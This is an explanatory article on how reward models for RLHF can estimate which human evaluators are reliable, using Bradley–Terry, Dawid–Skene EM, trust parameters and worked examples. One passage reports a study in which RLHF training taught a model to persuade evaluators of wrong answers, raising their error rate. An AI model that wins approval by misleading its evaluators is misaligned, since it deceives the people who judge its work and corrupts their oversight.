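# How a learned reward model can distinguish reliable from unreliable human evaluators

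## Reward models and the people whose judgements train them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a number to an output of an AI system, such as a chatbot's answer, as an estimate of how good that output is. Developers fit it to human judgements and then use it in place of the people, because people could never judge enough outputs to train a large system directly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT made it prominent in 2022, and it remains a standard way to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. The people who supply the judgements differ in care, knowledge and honesty, and the reward model learns from their mistakes as well as their sound judgements. Researchers have therefore studied whether a learning algorithm can work out, largely from the judgements themselves, which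 people to rely on.

In this field, an evaluator is a person whose judgements of AI outputs serve as training data. The literature also uses annotator, labeller, rater, worker, teacher and expert for the same role.

### From one comparison to a trained chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change (answer A). Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma" (answer B). The evaluator preferred answer A, which was also correct, since Zuma had left office in 2018.

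Each such choice between two outputs is called a comparison. Developers collect comparisons because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Before collecting them, developers have usually trained the chatbot to imitate good answers written by people, so it already follows instructions reasonably well.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the whole network until the preferred answers in the data tend to score higher than the rejected ones. The resulting function, written r, can score answers that no evaluator has seen.

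The last step trains the chatbot, which researchers call the policy. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored well. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a policy that drifts too far may find answers that the imperfect reward model scores well but that aren't good. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result of this step, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β·r), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the starting policy gave answers A and B equally often and the reward model scores A one point higher. With β = 1, the trained policy gives A about 2.7 times as often as B, and with β = 3, about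 20 times as often. A small error in the scores can therefore cause a large error in the policy's behaviour.

Some methods do not use a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It relies on the same assumption about how people choose, so it is equally vulnerable to unreliable evaluators.

### The Bradley–Terry model

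That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one output wins the comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 evaluators in 100 should choose A. Equal scores give 0.5. If r(A) = 102 and r(B) = 101, the probability is still 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference. Comparisons therefore can't determine a zero point, however many are collected, and a score of 102 is meaningful only relative to another score.

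Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the choice actually made. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. The size of the correction each vote causes equals the probability the formula gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 for a vote for A and 0.73 for a vote for B. A vote that contradicts the current scores here therefore causes a correction almost three times as large as a vote that confirms them. The larger correction is useful if the evaluator was careful and harmful if they clicked without reading, but the loss contains no term for who voted.

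Liu and colleagues state explicitly that the standard model assumes every evaluator chooses by the same mechanism. Halpern and colleagues describe the same assumption in terms of voting theory. It treats evaluators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. To see the consequences, suppose that careful evaluators choose A over B nine times in ten, and that some evaluators in the pool behave differently.

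| Who is in the pool | Share of votes for A | Fitted difference r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful evaluators only | 90% | 2.20 |
| 70% careful, 30% choosing at random | 78% | 1.27 |
| 70% careful, 30% always choosing the opposite | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% careful, 60% always choosing the opposite | 42% | −0.32 |

Random votes shrink A's lead, but A stays ahead as more data comes in. An evaluator who reverses their votes does more harm than one who votes at random, and once reversed votes outnumber careful ones, the reward model gives a higher score to the answer that names the wrong president.

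Many pipelines discard information even before this point. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that when developers reduce several votes to a majority label, a 3-to-2 vote enters training exactly like a 5-to-0 vote. If the model were fitted to the individual votes, the 3-to-2 vote would support a score difference of only about 0.4.

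The usual fix gives each evaluator a trust parameter α, which multiplies the score difference in the formula: P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α·(r(A) − r(B))). With a score difference of 1, an evaluator with α = 2 chooses A 88% of the time, one with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −1 chooses A only 27% of the time, so a learner should reverse that evaluator's votes. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that their version of this loss becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss when every α equals 1. Developers who use the ordinary loss are therefore trusting everyone equally, usually without saying so. The harder part is estimating the α values from data.

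### Why a judgement may depart from quality

Quality means how good an output is, and reliability means how closely an evaluator's judgements follow it, from always right through random to always reversed. The learner never observes quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish what is correct, what a person with limited time judges to be correct, and the learned score that imitates the person. The correct answer to the South African question is a matter of record, but this isn't true of most of what people ask chatbots. Huang and colleagues describe the "latent true preference" in their method as a statistical summary of many opinions and do not claim that it is the single right answer.

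Carelessness is the simplest cause of a bad judgement. An evaluator paid by the task may choose between two answers without reading them. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) studied crowd workers who judged whether statements were true. Random answers made up 27 of the 186 judgements examined in the first batch and 166 of 220 in the fourth. Unstable answers can also have causes other than haste. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found a PRISM participant who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They concluded that the participant had no preference to report, because nobody has views about a greeting but the form requires a score. Such inconsistencies persisted among evaluators who passed attention checks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which also screened for attention, had ten participants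 repeat their comparisons three days later, and they chose the same side 68% of the time. The sample is small (75 comparisons), but it suggests that a good deal of randomness remains after inattentive people are screened out.

A diligent evaluator may lack the relevant knowledge. Someone who last followed South African politics in 2016 would choose B in good faith, and might still be an excellent judge of cookery questions. Liu and colleagues object that the trust parameter, a single number per person, cannot express reliability that varies by subject. Expertise also matters outside factual questions. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts marked certain replies to people in distress as dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowd worker read the reply as validating or understanding, but no two experts ever disagreed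 in this way.

A person's reliability also depends on what they have to judge. Wen and colleagues gave 35 recruits three minutes each to check a model's answers about long passages of text. After the model had trained against a reward model built from public votes, it was hardly more accurate, but the recruits' error rate had risen from 40.8% to 48.2%. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted the wrong answer 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7%. The model was small by present standards, but the mechanism does not depend on size. Training rewards whatever persuades the evaluator, including wrong answers that are better argued.

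Unlike ignorance, systematic bias pushes judgements the same way on question after question. In the earlier example about the president, answer A is correct, but it is also longer, more polite and more cautious than B. An evaluator who always picks the longer answer would choose A, as would one who knows who the president is, so this comparison cannot tell them apart. Length bias is well documented. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets, so a reward model can learn to use length as a proxy for quality. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), some evaluators rated chatbot answers well for their apparent effort and density even when the cited sources were not credible.

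Evaluators are also suspected of favouring answers that agree with them, but the evidence for this bias is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far answers in three datasets endorsed the user's view. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowd-worker data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited across five countries. Much of this gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was warranted. Where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment.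 A bias may therefore depend on the particular pool of people and the question they are asked, so developers cannot assume that a correction measured on one pool will fit another.

There is less evidence of deliberate reversal, but it is easier to handle mathematically. An evaluator who consistently votes for the worse answer, out of malice or mischief, is as informative as a perfect one, provided that the learner knows to reverse the votes. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the vote matches the true preference, at 0 it is the exact opposite, and at one half it carries no information. Hosseini and colleagues therefore argue for trusting reliable evaluators, discounting random ones and inverting reversed ones, since a filter that discarded all bad evaluators would lose the information in the reversed votes. The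 reversed evaluators in their experiments are simulated, however, so the results don't show how often real people behave this way. There is better evidence of dishonesty for money. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement, cite work on labels chosen to maximise pay, which need not favour the worse answer.

Finally, evaluators may disagree because they want different things, which need not make them unreliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreements in two datasets of human preferences and attributed most of them to individual tastes and far fewer to outright errors in the answers. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. People disagreed about whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word answer was better, and neither side had made a mistake. Yet reward models trained on such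 pairs gave the favoured answer a lead similar to the one it would have had if people had broadly agreed, even when the training data included every individual vote.

A pooled reward model resolves such a split with a voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a random evaluator prefers the answer to a random alternative. For example, three correct answers to the South African question might be the bare name, answer A with its short caveat, and a long history of the office. If 60% of evaluators rank them from shortest to longest, and 40% put A first, the history second and the bare name last, then the bare name wins 60% of its comparisons on average, A wins 70% and the history 20%, so the reward model favours A. Reducing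 each pair to its majority label before training would put the bare name first, because 60% of evaluators prefer it to each of the other answers. This preprocessing step changes which answer the chatbot learns to give, even though the evaluators' opinions are the same. This is why, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference.

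A learner that gives each evaluator a trust parameter may well rate the 40% in this example as less reliable just because they are the minority. Asking people the same question twice would not protect them, because it exposes careless evaluators but not those who are consistently biased, consistently reversed or sincerely different. Ghafouri and colleagues describe three evaluators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive and actionable respectively. Each could be perfectly consistent and still disagree with the other two.

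Even removing inconsistent evaluators can favour some opinions over others. In a dataset of harm ratings, the same researchers found that the more consistent half of evaluators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Filtering out the inconsistent evaluators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers leave open whether the filtered data would train a better reward model.

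Anyone who trains on the judgements of many people therefore faces three questions. First, can a reward model identify reliable evaluators while it is still learning what is good, if it can only measure them against scores they helped to produce? Second, what does a small set of labelled examples add? These are outputs or comparisons whose right answer developers take as known, such as the name of a president, and crowd-work platforms call them gold or control questions. Third, how far can reliability be separated from quality, given that people who share a mistake agree with one another as readily as people who are right?

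## How agreement between evaluators reveals who is reliable

A learner with no known answers can still observe how often evaluators agree. Two evaluators who both follow quality must agree often, while someone who chooses at random agrees with everybody about half the time. Agreement rates are therefore evidence of reliability, and with at least three evaluators they can be enough to work out how often each one is right.

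### Three evaluators and no known answers

Suppose three evaluators judge the same long list of comparisons, and one output in each pair really is better. Evaluator 1 picks the better output 90% of the time, evaluator 2 80% and evaluator 3 60%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so evaluator 2 is no more likely to be wrong on the comparisons that evaluator 1 gets wrong. Two evaluators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so evaluators 1 and 2 agree 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Evaluators 1 and 3 agree 58% of the time, and evaluators 2 and 3 agree 56%. A developer can measure these three rates from the votes without knowing any right answer.

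Getting back from agreement to accuracy is easier after rescaling both. For an evaluator with accuracy p, let c = 2p − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. For a pair of evaluators, let m = 2 × (agreement rate) − 1. If a right vote scores +1 and a wrong vote scores −1, then c is an evaluator's average score. Two evaluators agree exactly when the product of their scores is +1, so m is the average of that product. For independent mistakes, the average of a product equals the product of the averages:

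m12 = c1 · c2

The three agreement rates give m12 = 0.48, m13 = 0.16 and m23 = 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels c2 and c3:

m12 · m13 / m23 = (c1 · c2)(c1 · c3) / (c2 · c3) = c1² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

So c1 = ±0.8. With the plus sign, c2 = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and c3 = 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2, and converting back gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%. With the minus sign, the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 40%, which produce the same agreement rates. Resolving this sign ambiguity requires an outside assumption, such as that most evaluators are right more often than wrong.

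Two evaluators would not be enough to determine each one's accuracy, because their single rate, m12 = 0.48, fits accuracies of 90% and 80% or 100% and 74% equally well.

The calculation needs many votes because it divides by a small number, and its estimate for any evaluator gets less precise when the others are less reliable. After 1,000 shared comparisons, chance alone would typically shift the measured agreement between evaluators 2 and 3 by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. Even if the other two rates were exactly right, that shift would lower the estimate for evaluator 1 to 86% or raise it to 97%.

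A developer who knows the evaluators' accuracies can best combine their votes by weighting each one by the logarithm of the odds that the evaluator is right, ln(p / (1 − p)). This weight is 2.20 for evaluator 1, 1.39 for evaluator 2 and 0.41 for evaluator 3. Evaluator 1 outweighs the other two together, so when they both disagree with evaluator 1, the odds are still 3 to 2 that evaluator 1 is right. A simple majority vote is right 87.6% of the time, less often than evaluator 1 alone.

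### Dawid and Skene's method

Real evaluators skip items, choose between more than two answers, and make some kinds of mistakes more often than others. A formula for three people cannot handle this. The standard solution comes from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often each observer makes errors in a patient's record when nobody knows the true entry.

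Their model describes each observer with a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each possible true answer and one column for each answer the observer might give. Each cell holds the probability of that response given that truth. Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbot comparisons, with three possible answers: A is better, B is better, or the two tie. When A is better, an evaluator who is reluctant to choose might answer "A" 60% of the time, "tie" 35% and "B" 5%, and these figures form the first row of that evaluator's matrix. A single accuracy figure would not show this tendency to call ties.

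The learner knows neither the true answers nor the matrices. If it had the answers, it could fill in the matrices by counting, and if it had the matrices, it could work out the likely answers by weighing the votes. Expectation–maximisation (EM) alternates between the two:

- In the expectation step (E-step), the learner holds the matrices fixed and computes, for each comparison, the probability of each possible true answer. It multiplies the answer's overall frequency by the probability that each evaluator would have voted as they did if that answer were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
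- In the maximisation step (M-step), the learner holds those probabilities fixed and recounts each evaluator's matrix. A vote for A on a comparison where A is 85% likely to be better counts as 0.85 of a correct vote and 0.15 of an error.

Suppose evaluators X, Y and Z judge five comparisons, each between an option A and an option B. To keep the arithmetic short, each evaluator has one accuracy figure instead of a full matrix, and A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. A common starting guess for the probability that A is better is the share of votes for A.

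| Comparison | X | Y | Z | Starting probability that A is better | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | B | B | B | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 3 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | B | B | A | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 5 | A | B | B | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The M-step estimates each evaluator's accuracy as the average probability of the answers they chose. X's answers have probabilities 1, 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, so X's accuracy is 0.73. Y's is 0.80 and Z's is 0.67. The E-step then uses these accuracies to revise the probability of each answer. In comparison 3, if A is better, X and Y are right and Z is wrong, which has probability 0.733 × 0.8 × 0.333 = 0.195. If B is better, the probability of the same votes is 0.267 × 0.2 × 0.667 = 0.036. The probability that A is better is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.036), or about 0.85. Another M-step changes the accuracies to 0.77 for X, 0.87 for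 Y and 0.59 for Z.

The gap between Y and Z has grown because each revision affects the next. Y never voted alone, so Y's estimated accuracy rises, Y's votes count for more, and the probable answers move closer to Y's votes, which raises Y's accuracy again. Repeating the two steps eventually brings the estimates to 100% for Y, 80% for X and 60% for Z. Dawid and Skene call EM a "slow but sure" way of finding the estimates that best explain the data, and in this example each late round closes only about a quarter of the remaining distance to the final values.

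Guaranteed convergence doesn't make EM's estimates trustworthy. Five comparisons cannot show that Y is infallible. The formula for three evaluators fails more obviously on the same votes, because it gives −0.6 for the square of X's rescaled accuracy, and a square can't be negative. EM always returns an estimate, so its overconfidence is harder to notice. One remedy is to start each evaluator with some imaginary votes. If each starts with four right answers and one wrong one, Y's estimated accuracy can't exceed 90% after five comparisons. The imaginary votes matter less as real ones accumulate.

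EM's result also depends on its starting point. Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but EM can stop at a local optimum, where small changes don't improve the fit even though a quite different solution would. If EM starts from vote shares, it will likely end near the majority's view.

Huang and colleagues turn an evaluator's confusion matrix into one reliability score by averaging its diagonal, the cells where the evaluator's answer matches the truth. An evaluator who picks the better answer 95% of the time but never calls a tie has diagonal entries of 0.95, 0 and 0.95, which average 0.63. One who picks the better answer only 60% of the time but recognises 90% of ties scores 0.70. The second evaluator ranks higher but is less useful, because preference training discards ties.

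### Hard items, and a model that learns alongside

Huang and colleagues argue that estimating the answers and the evaluators' confusion matrices together prevents the method from unfairly penalising evaluators who got ambiguous comparisons. This claim has little basis in the model, because a confusion matrix has no term for difficulty. When the learner considers A and B equally likely to be better, either choice counts as half a correct vote. An evaluator who mostly gets such comparisons will therefore look less reliable than one who gets easy ones.

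*Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) introduced GLAD, a model designed for images labeled by online workers. It jointly estimates the true label of each image, how easy each image is and how expert each worker is. The probability that a worker labels an image correctly is sigmoid(expertise × easiness), where easiness is always positive. A worker with expertise 2 is right 98% of the time on an image with easiness 2, but only 62% of the time on one with easiness 0.25. A mistake on an easy image therefore lowers a worker's estimated expertise far more than a mistake on a hard image. A worker with negative expertise tends to give the wrong label, most consistently on easy images.

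GLAD and the Dawid–Skene model can only estimate answers for items that somebody has already judged, but a reward model has to score new outputs. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) describes a method that can label new medical images. Several radiologists marked suspicious regions as cancerous or benign, and the only way to check was a biopsy, which is expensive and invasive. The method trains a classifier to predict the label from measurable features of the image while estimating each radiologist's accuracy.

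Each radiologist has a sensitivity, the share of real cancers they mark as cancer, and a specificity, the share of benign regions they mark as benign. In the E-step, the learner treats the classifier as one more voter, multiplying the odds implied by the radiologists' votes by the odds the classifier gives from the image alone. Suppose the classifier gives a region a 90% chance of being cancer, and two radiologists, who are right 80% and 60% of the time on both kinds of region, call it benign. The classifier's odds of 9 to 1 for cancer and the radiologists' combined odds of 6 to 1 against it leave a 60% chance of cancer. The M-step then re-estimates each radiologist's sensitivity and specificity and retrains the classifier on the revised probabilities. If the training software accepts only definite labels, a developer can represent an 80% probability by including eight copies of the example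 labelled cancer and two labelled benign.

The classifier lets the learner judge a radiologist even on images that no colleague examined. However, it learned from the same radiologists, so it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that one pair of numbers per radiologist is a simplification, because radiologists differ in which kinds of cancer they detect well. They also acknowledge that radiologists' mistakes are not fully independent, since nearly everybody recognises an advanced cancer. Agreement on easy cases can make evaluators look more skilled than they are on hard ones.

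### Two ways to describe an unreliable comparison

When evaluators compare two outputs, A and B, a score represents each output's quality, and the Bradley–Terry formula has to account for the evaluator's reliability. Researchers have used two main formulas, which make different assumptions about how an unreliable evaluator behaves. In both, d is the reward difference r(A) − r(B).

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a model called Crowd-BT, which gives each evaluator a probability q of reporting the choice that the Bradley–Terry model would produce. The rest of the time, the evaluator reports the opposite:

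P(A preferred to B) = q · sigmoid(d) + (1 − q) · sigmoid(−d)

An evaluator with q = 1 follows the ordinary formula, one with q = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with q = 0 always reverses their choice. The alternative, the scaled model sigmoid(α·d), uses the trust parameter α introduced earlier. The table compares an ordinary careful evaluator with two unreliable evaluators, one described by each model.

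| Reward difference d | Careful evaluator (q = 1 or α = 1) | Flip model, q = 0.8 | Scaled model, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard pair) | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 6 (easy pair) | 99.8% | 80% | 95% |

The two unreliable evaluators are almost indistinguishable on close calls and differ clearly only when one output is obviously better. In the flip model, the evaluator reverses one vote in five however easy the pair is, as might happen if they misread the instructions or click the wrong button. In the scaled model, the evaluator sees quality less sharply but can still recognise a large difference. Any evaluator with a positive α becomes nearly perfect on easy enough pairs, much as GLAD's workers do on easy images.

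The choice of model also affects how much an unexpected vote changes the scores. Suppose A scores 6 points higher than B and the evaluator chooses B. Under the scaled model with α = 0.5, the vote pushes the two scores together with a gradient of 0.48, compared with almost 1 in ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Under the flip model with q = 0.8, the gradient is only 0.007, because the model treats the vote as almost certainly one of the one in five that the evaluator reverses. This protects the reward model from careless clicks, but if A's high score is a mistake, the votes that could correct it also have very little effect. Hosseini and colleagues found that a flip-model learner improved more slowly than their scaled version in a simulated robot task, which fits this explanation, although a single task cannot establish it.

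Real carelessness seldom produces exact reversals. A person who isn't paying attention may choose whichever answer is on the left. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called FactorBT, in which an evaluator sometimes follows quality and otherwise responds to known but irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen. It also reviews BARP, a model in which an evaluator can consistently add or subtract points for items from a particular group. Both models can correct only biases that developers have thought to measure.

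### How a trust parameter changes during training

The scaled model suits reward models because developers can train it by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. Hosseini and colleagues use the scaled model in TriTrust-PBRL, which trains simulated robots from comparisons between recorded movements. TriTrust-PBRL learns one network that scores the movements and one trust parameter for each evaluator.

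Let y = 1 if the evaluator chose A and y = 0 if they chose B. The loss for one vote is the Bradley–Terry loss with α included:

loss = −[y · ln sigmoid(α·d) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − sigmoid(α·d))]

The derivative of this loss with respect to the product α·d is sigmoid(α·d) − y, the predicted probability of choosing A minus what happened. Changing α by a small amount changes the product by d times as much, so the chain rule gives:

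derivative with respect to α = (sigmoid(α·d) − y) · d

Gradient descent changes α in proportion to (y − sigmoid(α·d)) · d. If A scores higher than B, a vote for A raises the trust placed in the evaluator and a vote for B lowers it. The size of the change depends on d, so a vote on a pair with equal scores has no effect on trust.

Suppose every pair an evaluator sees has a reward difference of 2. The table shows the average change in trust per vote, before multiplying by the step size, at two current values of α.

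| Evaluator | Chooses the higher-scoring output | Average change at α = 0 | Average change at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 88% | +0.76 | +0.30 |
| Random | 50% | 0 | −0.46 |
| Reversed | 12% | −0.76 | −1.22 |

Trust stops changing, on average, when the predicted share of votes for the better-scoring output matches the actual share. This happens at α = 1 for the reliable evaluator, 0 for the random one and −1 for the reversed one. The same update rule produces all three results, so nobody has to classify evaluators in advance. Trust in an evaluator who always chooses the higher-scoring output would grow without limit, because the model always predicts a share slightly below 100%.

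The same loss trains the reward network, where multiplying each vote's effect by α discounts random evaluators and turns reversed votes around.

The two updates depend on each other, because trust measures agreement with the current scores, and the scores come from votes weighted by trust. If the scores ranked the movements backwards, the same updates would give reliable evaluators negative trust and reversed evaluators positive trust. To address this, Hosseini and colleagues start every movement with a score of zero and every evaluator with the same trust. Since all reward differences are zero, trust does not change at first, while the network learns equally from everyone's votes. The larger group of evaluators sets the initial direction of the scores. As the differences grow, evaluators who agree with that direction gain trust and the others lose it. The method therefore relies on a reliable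 majority, meaning that evaluators who follow quality outnumber those who systematically oppose it.

Three adjustments make this work in practice. The method limits trust values to between −1 and 1 and divides them by the largest absolute value, so the largest is always 1 or −1 and nobody's influence can grow indefinitely. It also multiplies each evaluator's loss in the reward update by a weight proportional to the size of their trust. An evaluator with a trust of 0.3 then has 9% of the influence of one with a trust of 1, rather than the 30% that trust alone would give. Finally, the method keeps this weight from feeding back into the trust update. Otherwise, the learner could reduce its loss by shrinking the trust of anyone whose votes were hard to predict, even if they were reliable.

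Hosseini and colleagues present the gradient argument as a description of the average change while the scores stay fixed, and they don't claim it proves that trust will converge. Individual steps use small random batches of votes, and the scores keep moving. A large network can also memorise the votes it trains on, including random ones. The scores for a random evaluator's pairs would then match that evaluator's choices, and their trust would rise even though their votes carry no information about quality. The argument that a random evaluator's trust drifts towards zero assumes that their votes are unrelated to the scores, which is no longer true once the network has fitted those votes. Estimating trust this way therefore depends on the network learning general patterns instead of memorising individual votes.

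### An EM algorithm for comparisons

Shejole and colleagues estimate the same scaled model with EM instead of gradient descent. Their algorithm, BoRaEM, gives each item its own reward value instead of using a neural network, so it can rank a fixed collection but can't score a new item. The algorithm makes it easier to see how evidence about each evaluator accumulates.

In Dawid and Skene's method, the hidden quantities are the right answers. BoRaEM instead introduces an artificial hidden number for each vote, called a Pólya–Gamma variable, for mathematical convenience. The logarithm of the sigmoid is awkward to maximise directly. If the learner knew the artificial number for each vote, the expression would become a simple quadratic, whose maximum it could calculate exactly. Since it does not know the number, the E-step substitutes the expected value. For a vote with predicted strength η =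 α·d, where d is now the winner's reward minus the loser's, that value is:

κ = tanh(η / 2) / (2η), or 1/4 when η = 0

The M-step then updates each evaluator's trust while holding the rewards fixed:

α = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of κ·d²)

Votes for the higher-reward item add to the top of this fraction and votes for the lower-reward item subtract from it, so the evaluator's trust has the same sign as the total. Suppose someone judges four pairs, each with a reward difference of 2, and chooses the higher-reward item three times. The sum of d is 2 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 4. Starting from α = 0, every κ is 1/4 and the new trust is 4 / (2 × 0.25 × 16) = 0.5. Recomputing κ and then the trust gives 0.541, and doing so again gives 0.548. The values approach 0.549, where the model predicts that this evaluator will choose the higher-reward item 75% of the time. If the evaluator had chosen the higher-reward item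 only once, the trust would have approached −0.549, and with two such choices it would have been zero.

With trust fixed, the best rewards solve a set of linear equations, which a computer can do quickly even for thousands of items. The algorithm alternates between updating trust and updating rewards several times within each M-step. It then shifts the rewards so that their average is zero. It also rescales them to a standard size, because doubling every reward and halving every trust value would predict the same votes. In practice, it also adds a constant to the denominator of the trust formula, which pulls trust values towards zero, especially for evaluators with few votes. With the default setting, the first estimate in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With forty votes in the same proportion, it would fall only to 0.49.

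Shejole and colleagues also prove that EM never makes the observed votes less probable and that it converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the fit. To analyze the M-step, they arrange the model as a table with a row for each evaluator and a column for each item. Each cell contains that evaluator's trust multiplied by that item's reward, so every row is a multiple of the same list of rewards. Each vote gives partial information about the difference between two cells in one row. Using existing mathematical results on recovering such tables from partial measurements, they show that any solution the M-step settles on lies within a calculable distance of the best solution to that step.

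This result is much weaker than a guarantee that BoRaEM finds the right rewards. A stationary point may not be the best overall fit, and even the best fit to noisy votes may not match the truth. The calculable distance is zero only if one list of rewards, multiplied by one trust value per evaluator, meets every target in the M-step exactly, and conflicting votes make that unlikely.

The assumptions are also far from real data. The proof requires every reward to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so rewards can differ by at most 0.2, and even a perfect evaluator would choose the better of two items at most 55% of the time. The published algorithm rescales rewards to a typical size of 1. Two of the conditions also seem to conflict. One rules out loops in any evaluator's comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A, which limits an evaluator to fewer distinct pairs than there are items.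 The other requires a minimum number of votes, which the constants in the proof put at millions for every combination of one evaluator and one item. The larger of the two real datasets that Shejole and colleagues used has 250,249 comparisons, less than one for every hundred such combinations. The theory helps explain why the alternating updates behave well, but only experiments can justify using BoRaEM on real judgements.

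### Evaluators who never judge the same pair

Dawid and Skene's method needs several people to judge the same items, which multiplies the cost of evaluation. A reward model can avoid this expense because its rewards connect comparisons made by different people.

A fixed list of items already provides some of this connection. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that evaluators can vote many times on the same pair without remembering their earlier choices. Evaluator 1 chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Under the scaled model, each rate corresponds to a difference of 1 on evaluator 1's scale, so the difference between A and C should be 2, and evaluator 1 would choose A over C 88% of the time. Evaluator 2 compares only A and C and chooses A 73% of the time, a difference of 1 on evaluator 2's scale. Evaluator 2's trust is therefore half of evaluator 1's, although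 the two never judged the same pair.

Even this requires evaluators to judge some of the same items. A shared reward model removes that requirement because it calculates each output's score from its features. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* took this approach, using EM to combine several people's judgements with the attributes of the objects they compared. A neural reward model extends the idea by learning which features matter.

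In the simplest case, answers have one feature, the number of correct facts x, and an answer's score is w × x, where w is a weight the model must learn. One evaluator compares answers about politics, another compares recipes and a third compares travel advice. From each evaluator's votes, the learner can estimate how strongly an additional correct fact affects that person's choices. This effect is α·w, where α is the evaluator's trust value. The learner can't separate α from w, but w is the same for everyone, so if the three products are 2, 1 and −1, the trust values must be in the ratio 2 : 1 : −1. The politics evaluator is twice as sensitive as the recipe evaluator, and either the travel evaluator votes in reverse or the other two do. With many features, each evaluator's votes give a vector of these products, one per feature. The vectors of reliable evaluators point in the same direction,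 a random evaluator's vector is close to zero and a reversed evaluator's vector points the opposite way.

This is the comparison of agreement rates in a different form. The three evaluators at the start had to vote on the same questions before anyone could check whether they agreed. Here, the learner checks whether evaluators respond to the same features in the same way.

This method works only to the extent that the same features indicate quality across different evaluators' comparisons. If the network treats recipes as unrelated to everything else, and one person judged all of them and always preferred the worse one, then reversed recipe scores with positive trust in that person would fit their votes just as well as correct scores with negative trust. The politics votes would not help the learner choose between the two. If the network instead learned from politics that accurate answers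 beat inaccurate ones, and applied that to recipes, the learner could tell that this person's votes were reversed.

Hosseini and colleagues rely on this connection in their robot experiments, where each simulated evaluator judges a private set of pairs. Their proof that the votes determine rewards and trust, apart from a common shift, scale and sign, assumes that evaluators share some comparisons. They therefore claim only that the shared network helps training, not that it guarantees a correct answer. How well it works depends on what the network carries over from one evaluator's comparisons to another's, which a developer would have to measure for each reward model and pool of evaluators.

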